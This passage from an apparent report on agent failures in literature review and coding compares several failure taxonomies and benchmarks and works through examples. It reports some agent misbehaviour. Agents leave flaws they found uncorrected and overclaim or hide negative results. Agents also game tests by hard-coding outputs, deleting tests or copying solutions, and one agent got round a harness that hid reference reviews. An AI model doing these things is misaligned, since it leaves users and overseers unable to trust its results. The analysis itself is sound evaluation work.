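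Most of these errors have counterparts in the GAIA list. Fabrication corresponds to an unsupported claim, and an ignored condition to a missed requirement. Yu and colleagues found underused evidence in 12 of MiroThinker's GAIA runs. The GAIA list does not include propagation, in which one error leads to another.

The other 25 tasks were unanswerable questions, made by changing a detail in a solvable question. Gemini's research agent recognised none of them as unanswerable. Salesforce's agent recognised 80%, but it also failed every answerable question in the set. GAIA cannot show whether an agent recognises unanswerable questions, because all its questions have answers. A literature review sometimes has to conclude that no eligible study exists, and an agent that always gives an answer will get such a review wrong.

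### Studies that the search misses

A GAIA agent can stop when it finds one page with the answer, but a reviewer who finds one good trial does not know how many others exist. The usual measure of success is recall, the share of eligible studies that the search finds.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, gave three chatbots with web search the questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews and asked for the original studies. Cochrane is known for its systematic reviews of medical evidence, which follow a set procedure to find and assess the eligible studies. An average reply included 39% of the studies that Cochrane's reviewers had used. The average was 63% for GPT-5.5, 37% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Replies included 43% of the studies when users described themselves as researchers and 36% when they described themselves as patients.

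These were ordinary chats, and a dedicated research agent might search for longer. Gemini's low recall may partly reflect short answers rather than poor searches, because it named four studies per reply on average, while the average Cochrane review included 22. Still, 114 of the 442 studies appeared in none of the 720 replies.

The replies tended to miss smaller studies. Studies that appeared in at least one reply had a median of 195 participants, compared with 97 for those that never appeared. Liu and colleagues found that, after adjusting for age, citations and free access, a study twice as large as another had 50% higher odds of being found.

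An invented example shows why this matters. Four trials tested whether a drug lowers blood pressure in people over 80, and the agent missed the least precise one, giving it a recall of 75%. To combine trials, reviewers often give each one a weight that depends on its precision:

weight = 1 / (standard error)²

pooled effect = Σ (weight × effect) / Σ weight

| Trial | Fall in blood pressure (mmHg) | Standard error | Weight | Found? |
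|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 2.0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 2.0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| D | −4 (a rise) | 2.5 | 0.16 | No |

The agent calculates an average fall of 3.0 mmHg from the three trials it found, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 5.3. The interval excludes zero, so the review reports that the drug works. Adding trial D, which the agent missed, lowers the estimate to 1.8 and gives an interval from −0.3 to 3.8, which includes zero. Checking the review's citations would not reveal the omission.

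The damage depends on what the missed trials found, as well as on recall. If trial D had also found a fall of 3 mmHg, including it would have left the estimate at 3.0 and only narrowed the interval.

Some missed studies result from ordinary process errors. *AutoSynthesis*, an agent that carries out meta-analyses (statistical poolings of studies), found five of the seven studies in a published meta-analysis. According to *AutoSynthesis* (2026), the agent's search overlooked one study, and it could not automatically retrieve the full text of the other, a blocked source of the kind seen on GAIA. The paper also gives a corrected recall of six out of seven, which allows for such access problems, but both studies are still missing for someone reading the review.

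Better queries can also find more of the eligible studies. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), a language model wrote database searches for 81 published reviews. Average recall was 0.62, and 18 searches found none of the eligible studies. A new prompt that had the model identify the population, treatment, comparison and outcome raised recall to 0.87 and cut the number of searches that found none to three. The test excluded searches that returned more than 1,000 records, so the gain may be smaller on broad topics.

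### Invented references and misused references

As in legal work, a reference can fail because the source does not exist or because it does not support the claim.

Invented references have begun to appear in published research. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked all papers from three major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one reference to a work that does not exist, and half of those were from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found a similar rise at a computing education conference, from 3 confirmed invented references in 2025 to 17 in 2026. A check of titles alone would have missed one reference, which had the title of a real paper but the wrong authors and a page number on which no paper starts.

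These counts come from papers with human authors, and they do not show whether an agent, a chatbot or a person produced each reference. For agents, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* reports invented or untraceable evidence in 13 to 61 of 100 research runs, depending on the system. In one run, the agent cited a Volkswagen web page as a "primary source" without ever opening it.

Estimates of how often real sources support the claims they are cited for vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites accuracy figures from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used the same type of measure on longer, harder tasks and got scores from 5% to 66%. The lowest scores may be partly due to pages that the checking program could not open. Even so, accuracy on easy requests is a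 poor guide to accuracy on hard ones.

Zhan and colleagues' results show why fabrication and misattribution should be counted separately. Salesforce's agent had one of the lower fabrication rates, at 11%, but the highest misattribution rate, at 21%. Misattribution needs a different remedy from unsupported claims on GAIA, because the agent already has a document that supports the statement. It needs to cite that document correctly, and further searching would not help.

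In a more serious case, no source supports the claim, but one appears to. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes a run in which the agent cited a study of how seismic waves weaken near the boundary of the Earth's core. The agent used the study to support an explanation based on chemical composition, but the study attributes the effect to temperature. The topic and figures matched, so a reader would need to follow the study's reasoning to notice the error.

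### Weak studies, wrong numbers and conflicting findings

A reviewer also has to judge how far to trust each study. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest large test of this skill. It compares agents' conclusions with those of over 9,000 Cochrane reviews. The Cochrane conclusions state how certain the evidence is, so an agent that presents a weak finding as settled can score lower.

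The score combines two measures:

- Precision is the share of the agent's statements that the Cochrane review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. If the review supports 8 of 20 statements and contradicts 2, precision is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.
- Recall here is the share of the facts in Cochrane's conclusion that the agent's conclusion covers.

The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.337. A true statement loses marks if the Cochrane review does not mention it, so this score does not mean that two thirds of the system's statements were false. Two medical experts also agreed only moderately on whether the review supported a statement (kappa 0.52).

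In this test, the harness hid the Cochrane reviews so that agents could not copy them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still reached one by entering an identifier it remembered into another database, and the researchers blocked that route. When agents could use the reviews, their scores rose by 0.02 to 0.17. Consumer products such as Google's AI Overview, tested without restrictions, scored between 0.36 and 0.52. Search failures cannot explain all the errors, because Jung and colleagues found incomplete and sometimes contradictory conclusions even when the right one was available to read.

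The score does not isolate errors in weighing studies or show how often agents use retracted studies, which journals have withdrawn because of error or misconduct. An agent might read a copy of a retracted paper on a website that does not show the retraction notice. The agent's trace would contain a real source, an accurate summary and a correct citation, so the claim would pass Zhan and colleagues' checker. The closest DEFT category is a missing cross-check. As with a repealed statute, the remedy is to check the status of the source.

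Wrong numbers are easier to fit into the GAIA list. In the blood pressure example, suppose the agent mistakes trial A's standard error of 2 for a standard deviation. It converts the figure by dividing by 10, the square root of the trial's 100 participants, and gets a standard error of 0.2. Trial A's weight rises from 0.25 to 25, so it dominates the result. The pooled fall is now 2.0 mmHg with an interval from 1.6 to 2.4, which is far narrower than the evidence supports. This is misread evidence, but a better file reader would not prevent the mistake, because the agent copied the number correctly and misunderstood what it measured. Zhan and colleagues' method would class many wrong numbers as fabrications, so their rates do not show how common such mistakes are.

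Reports can also overlook disagreements between studies. Yu and colleagues found neglected contradictions or sourcing bias in 10 of 100 reports from one system and 23 of 100 from the other. They used one label for both faults, so the number of reports that neglected contradictions is unknown.

Zhan and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Agents used less of the evidence they found late in a run, even as its relevance improved, so a late contradictory study might have little influence. They also report that agents prefer information that many passages repeat. Among the most relevant groups of passages, agents ignored 84% of small groups and 74% of large ones. However, this apparent preference could come from how they counted. A group counted as used if the agent used even one passage in it, so a large group had more chances to count as used. If agents used each passage 5% of the time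 regardless of its content, they would ignore 86% of groups with three passages and 74% of groups with six.

### Flaws that agents notice and leave in place

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, the largest of these studies of scientific work, covers 800 runs by eight combinations of model and harness. Each combination received 100 research tasks taken from published papers, without the papers' methods or conclusions. Agents had to form a hypothesis, search the literature, run computations, write a report and review it. A judge agent then checked the report, code, data and logs for 45 failure patterns and found an average of 16 per run.

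Only some of the results apply to literature review:

| Failure pattern | Share of runs | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a serious flaw in self-review and not correcting it | 82.5% | Both |
| Overclaiming or hiding negative results | 78.1% | Both |
| Drawing a conclusion that the method does not support | 77.5% | Mainly experiments |
| Writing code that differs from the described method | 72.1% | Experiments |
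| Testing a result in a circular way | 69.0% | Experiments |
| Stopping the literature search too soon | 54.9% | Literature review |
| Finding relevant knowledge but not using it in the design | 33.9% | Mainly experiments |
| Citing a source that does not support the claim | 19.0% | Literature review |

The percentages in the "both" rows come from runs that included experiments. They could be quite different for an agent that only reads papers.

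In one experiment, an agent compared a simple, interpretable model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network baseline. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the neural network had barely learned anything. In its self-review, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable". It did not retrain the network, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% improvement.

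None of the eight GAIA failure modes describes this well, because the agent performed the check but made no correction afterward. A reminder to review the work would therefore change nothing. The paper proposes that the software reject a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim. The researchers did not test this rule, but it could work just as well for a literature review.

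In one literature task, the agent's search was shallow, though it would look thorough if judged by the number of results. The agent ran 15 broad queries and collected 8,729 works, fewer than half of which had abstracts. It reported that 4% met its criteria, but that figure depended mostly on how much irrelevant material the queries had returned. It opened only a few sources, including the most relevant review, which it gave little attention.

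*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* attributes the uncorrected flaws to the models rather than the harnesses, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. But the design cannot separate the two causes, since no model ran in more than one harness (six ran in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI) and every harness let the agent submit a report without fixing the problems it had found. The judge agreed well with experts overall (kappa 0.75), but the paper does not report agreement for individual patterns.

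### Adding scientific judgment to a general taxonomy

Developers can extend a general taxonomy to cover scientific work. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) did this in *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* for agents that design optical devices with engineering software. The tasks are not literature review, but in 10 of the 26 the agent starts from a published paper and tries to reproduce the device it describes.

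They began with nine failure types from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, covering execution, coherence and verification. They then added five:

- misusing reference information, for example by misinterpreting a convention in a source
- relying on physical assumptions that do not fit the task
- committing to a design whose requirements cannot all hold together
- drawing a conclusion that the experiments do not support
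- continuing with an approach that earlier feedback has contradicted

The first four form a new family called scientific judgment, and the fifth extends the coherence family. The first and fourth could be useful for literature review with almost no changes. The fifth resembles the uncorrected flaws in the 800 research runs. In one design task, GLM 5.3 Flash found a sign error and calculated the correction, then kept using the original method.

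GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 89 traces with the 14 types. It found that a third of the design traces from GLM 5.3 Flash contained physical assumptions that did not fit the task, and that half of those from Gemini 4 Argon had inadequate validation. No person checked these labels, so the proportions are tentative.

The new failure types did not explain most of the weak results on the reproduction tasks. Of 24 traces in which the agent failed to beat the published device, 21 showed no failure except not following instructions. The judge found no errors of scientific judgment in any reproduction trace. It may have missed some, but an agent can also make reasonable choices and still not find a design as good as the published one. Momeni and colleagues required an identifiable mistake for every label, so a poor result alone did not count. A literature review could fall short in the same way if its search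 is sensible and its summaries are accurate, but it misses the explanation a specialist would have seen.

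## Writing software from a specification

Unlike a legal memo or a literature review, a program can be run to see what it does. Agents do this to check their own work, and benchmarks do it to grade that work. Both rely on automated tests, so the accuracy of the checks and grades depends heavily on how well the tests reflect the specification.

### Fixing a bug and building from a specification

Most studies of coding agents are about fixing bugs, including those that use SWE-bench, the source of TRAIL's software traces. In these tasks, someone has already noticed what is wrong, and the fix is usually small. In SWE-bench Verified, a subset checked by people, the original human fixes changed 38 lines on average.

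An agent that builds from a specification has to decide which parts to write or change, how they fit together and when the work is complete. Four recent studies set tasks that are closer to this:

- Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 changes to 41 projects, including both repairs and new features. The agent gets a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests will call. The human solutions changed 107 lines in four files on average.
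- Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Lolbench*, give the agent a design proposal that developers of a large open-source system wrote before making the change. One proposal asks for a new parser for Python, the part that works out the structure of a program. The proposals average 5,000 words and the systems 2.4 million lines, and the human developers changed about 5,500 lines for each proposal.
- *SWE-AGI* (2026) has agents build complete systems from official standards. They write in MoonBit, a language so new that there is little existing code to copy.
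- In *SpecFirst* (2026), the agent has to recreate an existing program. It tries out the original, writes a specification of what it observes, and then writes the code.

SWE-Bench Pro is still close to bug fixing, because its list of requirements gives the agent most of what it would otherwise have to work out. LoLBench best matches the work described at the start, although its agents extend an existing system rather than build one from scratch.

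### SWE-Bench Pro's failures in 2025

Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run from six models and assign the run one of nine labels. The table gives the shares for three of the models, calculated from the published counts.

| Failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete solution | 37% | 11% | 11% |
| Syntax error | 23% | 8% | 3% |
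| Misuse of tools | 18% | 70% | 5% |
| Ran out of context | 7% | 2% | 32% |
| Stuck in a loop | 1% | 1% | 19% |
| Wrong file | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Ignored instruction | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Missed special case | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 7% | 5% | 28% |

All three models used the same harness on the same benchmark, but their failure mixes differ. The distance D between the mixes is 0.53 for Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, 0.63 for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, and 0.72 for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4. All three distances exceed the largest distance between two domains in AgentRx.

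The labels are rough. A judge that reads only the last 20 turns will miss a requirement that the agent misread at the start. Each run was also limited to 50 turns and $2, so some agents may have failed only because they were slow or expensive. GPT-4o's counts add up to 789 failures, although the public set has only 731 tasks.

The shares are also out of date. GPT-5 had the best score in these limited runs, at 25.9%. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *SWE-bench Pro*, a page of scores collected by the software vendor Morph, listed two leaders in November 2026. Muse Spark 1.1 had 61.5% in the standard harness of Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, and Claude Opus 5.5 had a company-reported 89.9%.

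OpenAI also audited the benchmark and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the prompt doesn't mention, some prompts are misleading, and some tests are so weak that an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

OpenAI's agent-assisted review found 27.4% of the benchmark's tasks broken, so an agent that solved every sound task and no others would score 72.6%. A score of 80.3% must include at least 7.7 points from broken tasks. Weak tests were the main fault in only 4.1% of the tasks, so if the review is right, agents also passed some tasks with hidden or misleading requirements. They may have worked out the requirements from nearby code, guessed them or remembered the original solution.

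### LoLBench's seven phases

Peng and colleagues tested six models in five harnesses, 28 combinations in all, on 100 proposals. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 52.7% of the tests for new behaviour but fully solved only 14 tasks. The median agent solved two.

Agents sometimes score higher than this even when changes are long and instructions are brief. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the problems on DeepSWE, a benchmark with brief prompts, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. DeepSWE's solutions average about 1,700 lines, but its projects average only 67,000 lines, compared with 2.4 million in LoLBench. The size of the existing system may explain the difference, though the benchmarks also used different tests and models.

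The table lists all 24 failure modes in LoLBench's taxonomy. The shares pool the published results of the 28 agents.

| Phase | Failure modes | Detected by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the request | Misreading a requirement; missing a constraint; covering only part of the request; misjudging its scope | LLM judge | 6.0% |
| Planning | Making a flawed plan; abandoning the plan | LLM judge | 5.6% |
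| Finding the code | Missing a relevant file; working on the wrong file; missing related modules | Rules | 33.3% |
| Editing | Making a wrong change; leaving out a change in relevant code; producing nothing; giving up early | Rules | 27.3% |
| Verification | Running no tests; not testing after the last edit; writing a test and never running it; misreading a test result | Rules | 15.1% |
| Self-repair | Not checking a repair; repeating attempts that don't work; retrying without a change; undoing its own edit | Rules | 12.2% |
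| Tool use | Not retrying a failed tool; resubmitting a patch that cannot be applied; using a file path that does not exist | Rules | 0.4% |

The analysis of each failed run has three steps:

1. A program converts the trace into a standard list of messages, tool calls and results. Fixed rules then look for signs of 18 of the failure modes. For example, if the agent changed only some of the files that the human developers changed, the rules record a missed module.
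2. An LLM judge looks for the other six modes in the task and the trace. It does not see the human solution or know whether the run failed, and it must cite the steps that support its verdict.
3. Each finding gets a weight of 1.0 for high confidence or 0.6 for medium, and the program divides one unit of failure in proportion to these weights. If a run has a missed module with high confidence and an untested last edit with medium confidence, the first gets 1 / 1.6 = 0.625 of the failure and the second gets 0.375.

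Dividing each failure avoids the order effect that Beesetty found, because no run is assigned entirely to one category. But the weights measure confidence that something happened, not how much it contributed to the failure. If an agent made a wrong change and ran no tests, and both findings had high confidence, the failure would be divided equally between them, even if tests would not have revealed the mistake.

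The method probably also understates misunderstandings. The judge is instructed to be conservative and to lower its confidence when a model's reasoning is hidden, and the analysis drops low-confidence findings. These instructions don't apply to the rules. The low share of misunderstandings is therefore weak evidence that agents understand proposals well.

The harness changes the mix of failures here too, though less than the model did in SWE-Bench Pro. For GLM-5.2, D between Claude Code and Codex is 0.19, mostly because missed modules make up a larger share of failures in Codex.

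### Which failures recur from GAIA

The table matches both sets of categories with the eight GAIA failure modes, judging by their definitions.

| GAIA failure mode | LoLBench | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked source | None | None |
| Wrong source | Working on the wrong file | Wrong file |
| Omitted step | Missing a relevant file; skipping tests; not checking a repair; giving up early | None |
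| Misread evidence | Misreading a test result | None |
| Unsupported claim | Using a file path that does not exist | None |
| Missed requirement | All four modes under "understanding the request" | Ignored instruction; missed special case |
| Premature commitment | None | None |
| Lost thread | Abandoning the plan; repeating attempts that don't work | Ran out of context; stuck in a loop |
| No counterpart | Missing related modules; leaving out a change; making a wrong change; making a flawed plan; undoing its own edit | Wrong or incomplete solution; syntax error; misuse of tools |

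The LoLBench failure modes with a counterpart in GAIA make up at most about 35% of the failures. That share rises to about 77% if leaving out a change and missing related modules also count as omitted steps.

These two failures belong in a separate category under the rule that a label should cover only failures with the same remedy. On GAIA, a developer can tell the agent to scroll to the end of a page or check each condition in the question. In a large system, the agent doesn't know which files it has missed, so it needs a way to find them, such as a tool that lists every place where the program uses a given function. There is still a case for counting the two failures with those on GAIA, since the agent fails to do something that the task requires.

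Of the failure patterns on GAIA, skipped checks recur most clearly in software written from specifications. Running no recognised tests alone accounts for about 11% of failures on LoLBench, and it was the most common verification failure for all 28 agents. A reminder to test the final version would help in software for the same reason that a reminder to check the answer helps on GAIA.

Misread test results account for only 0.4% of the failures in LoLBench, although misread output was the most consistent of the large categories in AgentRx. The share is probably so low because the label covers only test results. An agent that misreads existing code and then changes it wrongly would fall under "making a wrong change", which accounts for 17% of the failures.

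Lost context was a serious problem for some models in 2025. Running out of context and getting stuck in loops made up half of Sonnet 4's failures on SWE-Bench Pro. LoLBench has no label for running out of context, but some agents still repeat attempts that don't work, which is one of the two main problems in self-repair.

Tool misuse seems to have become less common. It was GPT-5's largest failure category in SWE-Bench Pro in 2025, yet all of LoLBench's tool failures together come to under half a percent. Part of the drop comes from the definitions, since SWE-Bench Pro counted any tool misuse that kept the agent from gathering information or making its changes, while LoLBench counts only mechanical errors the agent did not recover from. Even so, a developer in 2026 should expect fewer such failures than the SWE-Bench Pro figures suggest.

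Agents in LoLBench don't encounter blocked sources because they work without internet access, and everything they are meant to use is already on the computer.

### Changes missing in other modules

In about 32% of LoLBench's failures, the agent changed some of the right files but missed others. Incomplete fixes were also the most common failure in HarnessX's bug-fixing runs.

LoLBench's figure may be too high because its rule for labelling failures compares the agent's files with those in the human solution. The human solutions changed 65 files on average, so almost any failed attempt at a large task will have missed some of them. An agent might also choose a sound design that needs fewer files, which the tests allow because they check only what the program does. Applying the same rule to successful runs would show how often an agent can leave out some of those files and still succeed.

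Two other results suggest that the problem is real. Agents opened between 46% and 86% of the existing files that the human developers had changed. Leaving out one agent that often ran out of time, they edited only 37% to 65% of them. Peng and colleagues also gave three agents a list of files and a description of the functions to write, both taken from the human solution:

| Agent | Solved from the proposal alone | Solved with the added details |
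|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

The gains are large, but knowing where to make changes can't explain all of them, because the agents also learned the names and forms of the functions. The best agent still failed two thirds of the tasks.

Like a contract that a legal agent never considers, a missed module leaves no sign in the finished work. But it is often easier to discover, because compiling or running the program may produce an error, which can't happen with a memo. For example, if a function has changed and another module still calls the old version, the program may fail to compile or may crash when run.

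### Broken features and parts that do not fit

An agent that adds a feature can break one that already worked. GAIA can't reveal this because its agents mostly read and have nothing to break. LoLBench measures it with tests that passed before the agent started. After the agents' changes, the software passed only 66% to 81% of these tests, excluding the agent that often ran out of time. A single mistake that stops a system from compiling can make all its tests fail, so the number of separate mistakes is unknown.

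None of LoLBench's 24 failure modes covers breaking an existing feature, although its tests check for this. A run that breaks one might instead be labelled as a wrong change or a missed module. Developers who want to know how often agents break existing features therefore need the test results as well as the labels.

New parts can also fail to fit together. Suppose one module of the invoice program stores prices in pence and another expects pounds. Each works correctly alone, but every invoice is wrong by a factor of 100. LoLBench's tasks create many opportunities for such mismatches because the proposals mention only 7.3% of the classes (named units of code) that the human developers changed, and the agent has to find or choose the rest. Neither LoLBench nor SWE-Bench Pro has a separate label for mismatched parts, so the share of failures they cause is unknown.

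### Requirements that nobody wrote down

*RepoMAS* (2026) lists GAIA among the benchmarks that don't include incomplete specifications. Some coding benchmarks also avoid them. *SLR-Eval* (2026) points out that SWE-bench Verified left out tasks with unclear descriptions, even though real specifications often contain hidden assumptions and omissions.

When Deng and colleagues gave agents only the problem statement, without the detailed requirements, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. But many of the extra failures may have been good solutions that the tests rejected. For example, one task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online catalogue. Under the full requirements, the program must call this source `google_books`. An agent without that detail might reasonably call it `googlebooks`, write a program that works and still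 fail the tests.

Hidden conventions are a more realistic difficulty in private companies. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on non-public company code, with tasks such as billing and tax calculation. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, solved 38.8%. This figure is rough because there were only ten tasks, and it doesn't show how many failures came from unfamiliar conventions.

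A complete specification does not guarantee a correct program either. *SpecFirst* examined 50 failed tests by hand and found that the specification had omitted the tested behaviour in only 10% of them. In 52%, the most common type of failure, the specification was correct but the program did not follow it. The sample is small and agents had written the specifications, but better specifications alone would not have prevented most of these failures.

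Security flaws often come from unstated requirements. In the invoice program, a customer might see another customer's address by changing the invoice number in a web link. Every invoice would still have the right items and tax, so tests of those features would pass. Neither taxonomy has a category for security flaws, and Deng and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks add security analysis. A low count of security failures in a study using these taxonomies would therefore not show that the software was secure.

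The GAIA label "missed requirement" fits poorly here because the specification did not state the requirement. An agent would have to know that privacy matters whenever a program stores addresses, much as a junior lawyer knows not to show a privileged memo to the other side.

### Passing tests and breaking a written rule

A program can also pass all the tests the agent sees and break a rule that the specification states plainly. Suppose the invoice specification tells the agent to calculate the tax on each item, round it to the nearest penny, and add up the results. The agent writes this:

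```python
def total_tax(prices, rate):
    return round(sum(prices) * rate, 2)
```

The function adds up the prices first and rounds only once. At a tax rate of 20%, it gives these results:

| Prices | Required tax | Program's result | Does a visible test check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10.00 | £2.00 | £2.00 | Yes |
| £5.00 and £2.50 | £1.50 | £1.50 | Yes |
| None | £0.00 | £0.00 | Yes |
| £0.33, three times | £0.21 | £0.20 | No |

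The tax on one 33p item is 6.6p, which rounds to 7p, so the tax on three should be 21p. The program instead takes 20% of the 99p total, which is 19.8p, and rounds it to 20p. All three visible tests pass, and they execute every line of the function, so line coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, would be 100%.

Peng and colleagues produced such errors on purpose to measure how many the tests would miss. They made 1,688 faulty versions of the human solutions that broke a requirement in the proposal but left existing features intact. Most implemented a stated requirement with a small error, such as a wrong default value or limit. The projects' original tests for the new behaviour caught 61% of the faulty versions.

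The original tests may look weaker than they were in practice, because LoLBench keeps only those that check the system from outside. The projects' tests of internal functions could have caught more. Peng and colleagues added 754 tests, which raised the share caught to 96%, but they wrote most of these to catch versions that the original tests had missed. The larger set would probably catch a smaller share of new errors.

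Human reviewers find further problems. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches by agents. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each patch. They would not have merged about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

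That estimate allows for the reviewers' inconsistency. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches they reviewed, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

The maintainers rejected patches for failing to solve the problem, damaging other code, or having poor code quality. Only the first two reasons clearly concern what the program does, so the half of patches that maintainers would reject is not the share that break a specification. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the tasks were small bug fixes. METR also notes that, unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, and it does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on their abilities.

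More recent models still show a gap. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports a basic score and a stricter one that also considers design and taste:

| Model | Basic score | Score with design and taste |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first of the four on the basic score and last on the stricter one. Taste is partly subjective, and an automated judge gives some of the verdicts, but a team that chose its agent by the basic score could end up with code that is harder to maintain.

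### Agents that exploit the tests

The rounding error could be an honest mistake, but agents can also make tests pass without doing the work. An agent that has seen the first invoice test could add a line that returns £2.00 whenever the only price is £10.00. It could also delete a failing test or copy a solution it was not supposed to see.

Benchmark developers take precautions against this. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes removing the later history of each project from the test computer, because that history contains the human solution. Peng and colleagues cut off internet access for the same reason.

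Agents still cheat when the work is hard enough. In *Vero* (2026), they had to write software and prove that it met formal specifications. Graders rejected GPT-5.5's work as cheating on 14% of the specifications it failed to satisfy. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 left no proof for about 78% of the specifications they failed to satisfy. GPT-5.5 made more progress overall, so its cheating may partly reflect that it attempted more of the hardest proofs. The 14% is a share of its failures on tasks that required proofs, so it gives little indication of how often agents cheat on ordinary tests.

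Exploiting a test does not fit any of the eight GAIA failure modes, although some agents in HarnessX exploited the format of GAIA's expected answers. It also needs a different remedy from skipped checks, because telling an agent to run the tests again wouldn't help when the tests already pass. Tests that the agent can't see or edit make cheating harder, and a reviewer who reads the code would notice a line written for one particular price.

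### Running the program and proving it correct

Software still has an advantage over law and science because a computer can easily check much of the work. An agent that writes a faulty function can run it, read the error message and try again. A legal agent has no similar test to detect that it has counted a deadline from the wrong event. Syntax errors and mismatched parts should therefore be easier to remove than errors of legal judgment, provided the agent runs the program.

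Formal verification can catch errors on inputs that nobody thought to test. Someone writes a requirement as a mathematical statement, and a person or a language model writes a proof that the program satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker then examines every step. For the invoice, the statement could be that for every list of prices, the result equals the sum of the separately rounded taxes. Three items at 33p contradict this for the faulty function, so the checker would reject any attempted proof, even if nobody had thought of that case.

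Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the proof checker rejects anything invalid and the agent has to try again. Invented steps therefore do little harm in a proof, though they can ruin a legal memo.

The main objection used to be cost, since formal verification took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains how the project worked:

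1. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of varied inputs in search of a crash.
2. The project converted these tests automatically into formal statements that no input up to 64 megabytes causes a failure.
3. Claude wrote the proofs, about 180 million lines in total, for a proof checker called Rocq.
4. Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed, including a security flaw in the widely used library libexpat.

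The proofs go well beyond testing because they cover every input up to the limit, but they establish only what the statements describe. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to 239 starting points in the libraries and assume a particular model of the processor and operating system. They show that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The faulty invoice function returns the wrong tax but never crashes on ordinary prices, so it would satisfy a statement of that kind.

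Another of the project's proofs comes closer to checking software against a specification. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a format for compressed data, matches the format's published standard. This demanding proof was possible because engineers had already written an exact standard, which a client who wants an invoice program has usually not done.

The software discussed so far already existed, and building verified software from the start is harder. In *Vero*, agents failed most often, at 47.1%, on statements that an output accounts for all the relevant inputs. Completeness is thus hard for coding agents too, as it is in legal memos and literature reviews. But the checker reports missing proofs, and literature reviews have no equivalent check for missing studies.

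Once proofs become easy to produce, the main risk is a wrong specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Their employer, Runtime Verification, specialises in formal verification, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but the invoice example supports it. If the person who writes the formal statement misreads the rule and asks for the tax on the total price, rounded once at the end, the checker will accept the faulty function, and the client will charge the wrong tax despite having a proof that the program is correct.

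An agent that wrote both the formal statement and the program could make the same mistake. It might misunderstand the client and then prove that its code matches the misunderstanding. A person who knows what the client wants therefore has to check the statement and notice anything missing from it. The statement is much shorter than the proof, but it is often hard for a non-specialist to read. A program proved to match the statement could still show one customer another's address if the statement didn't forbid it.
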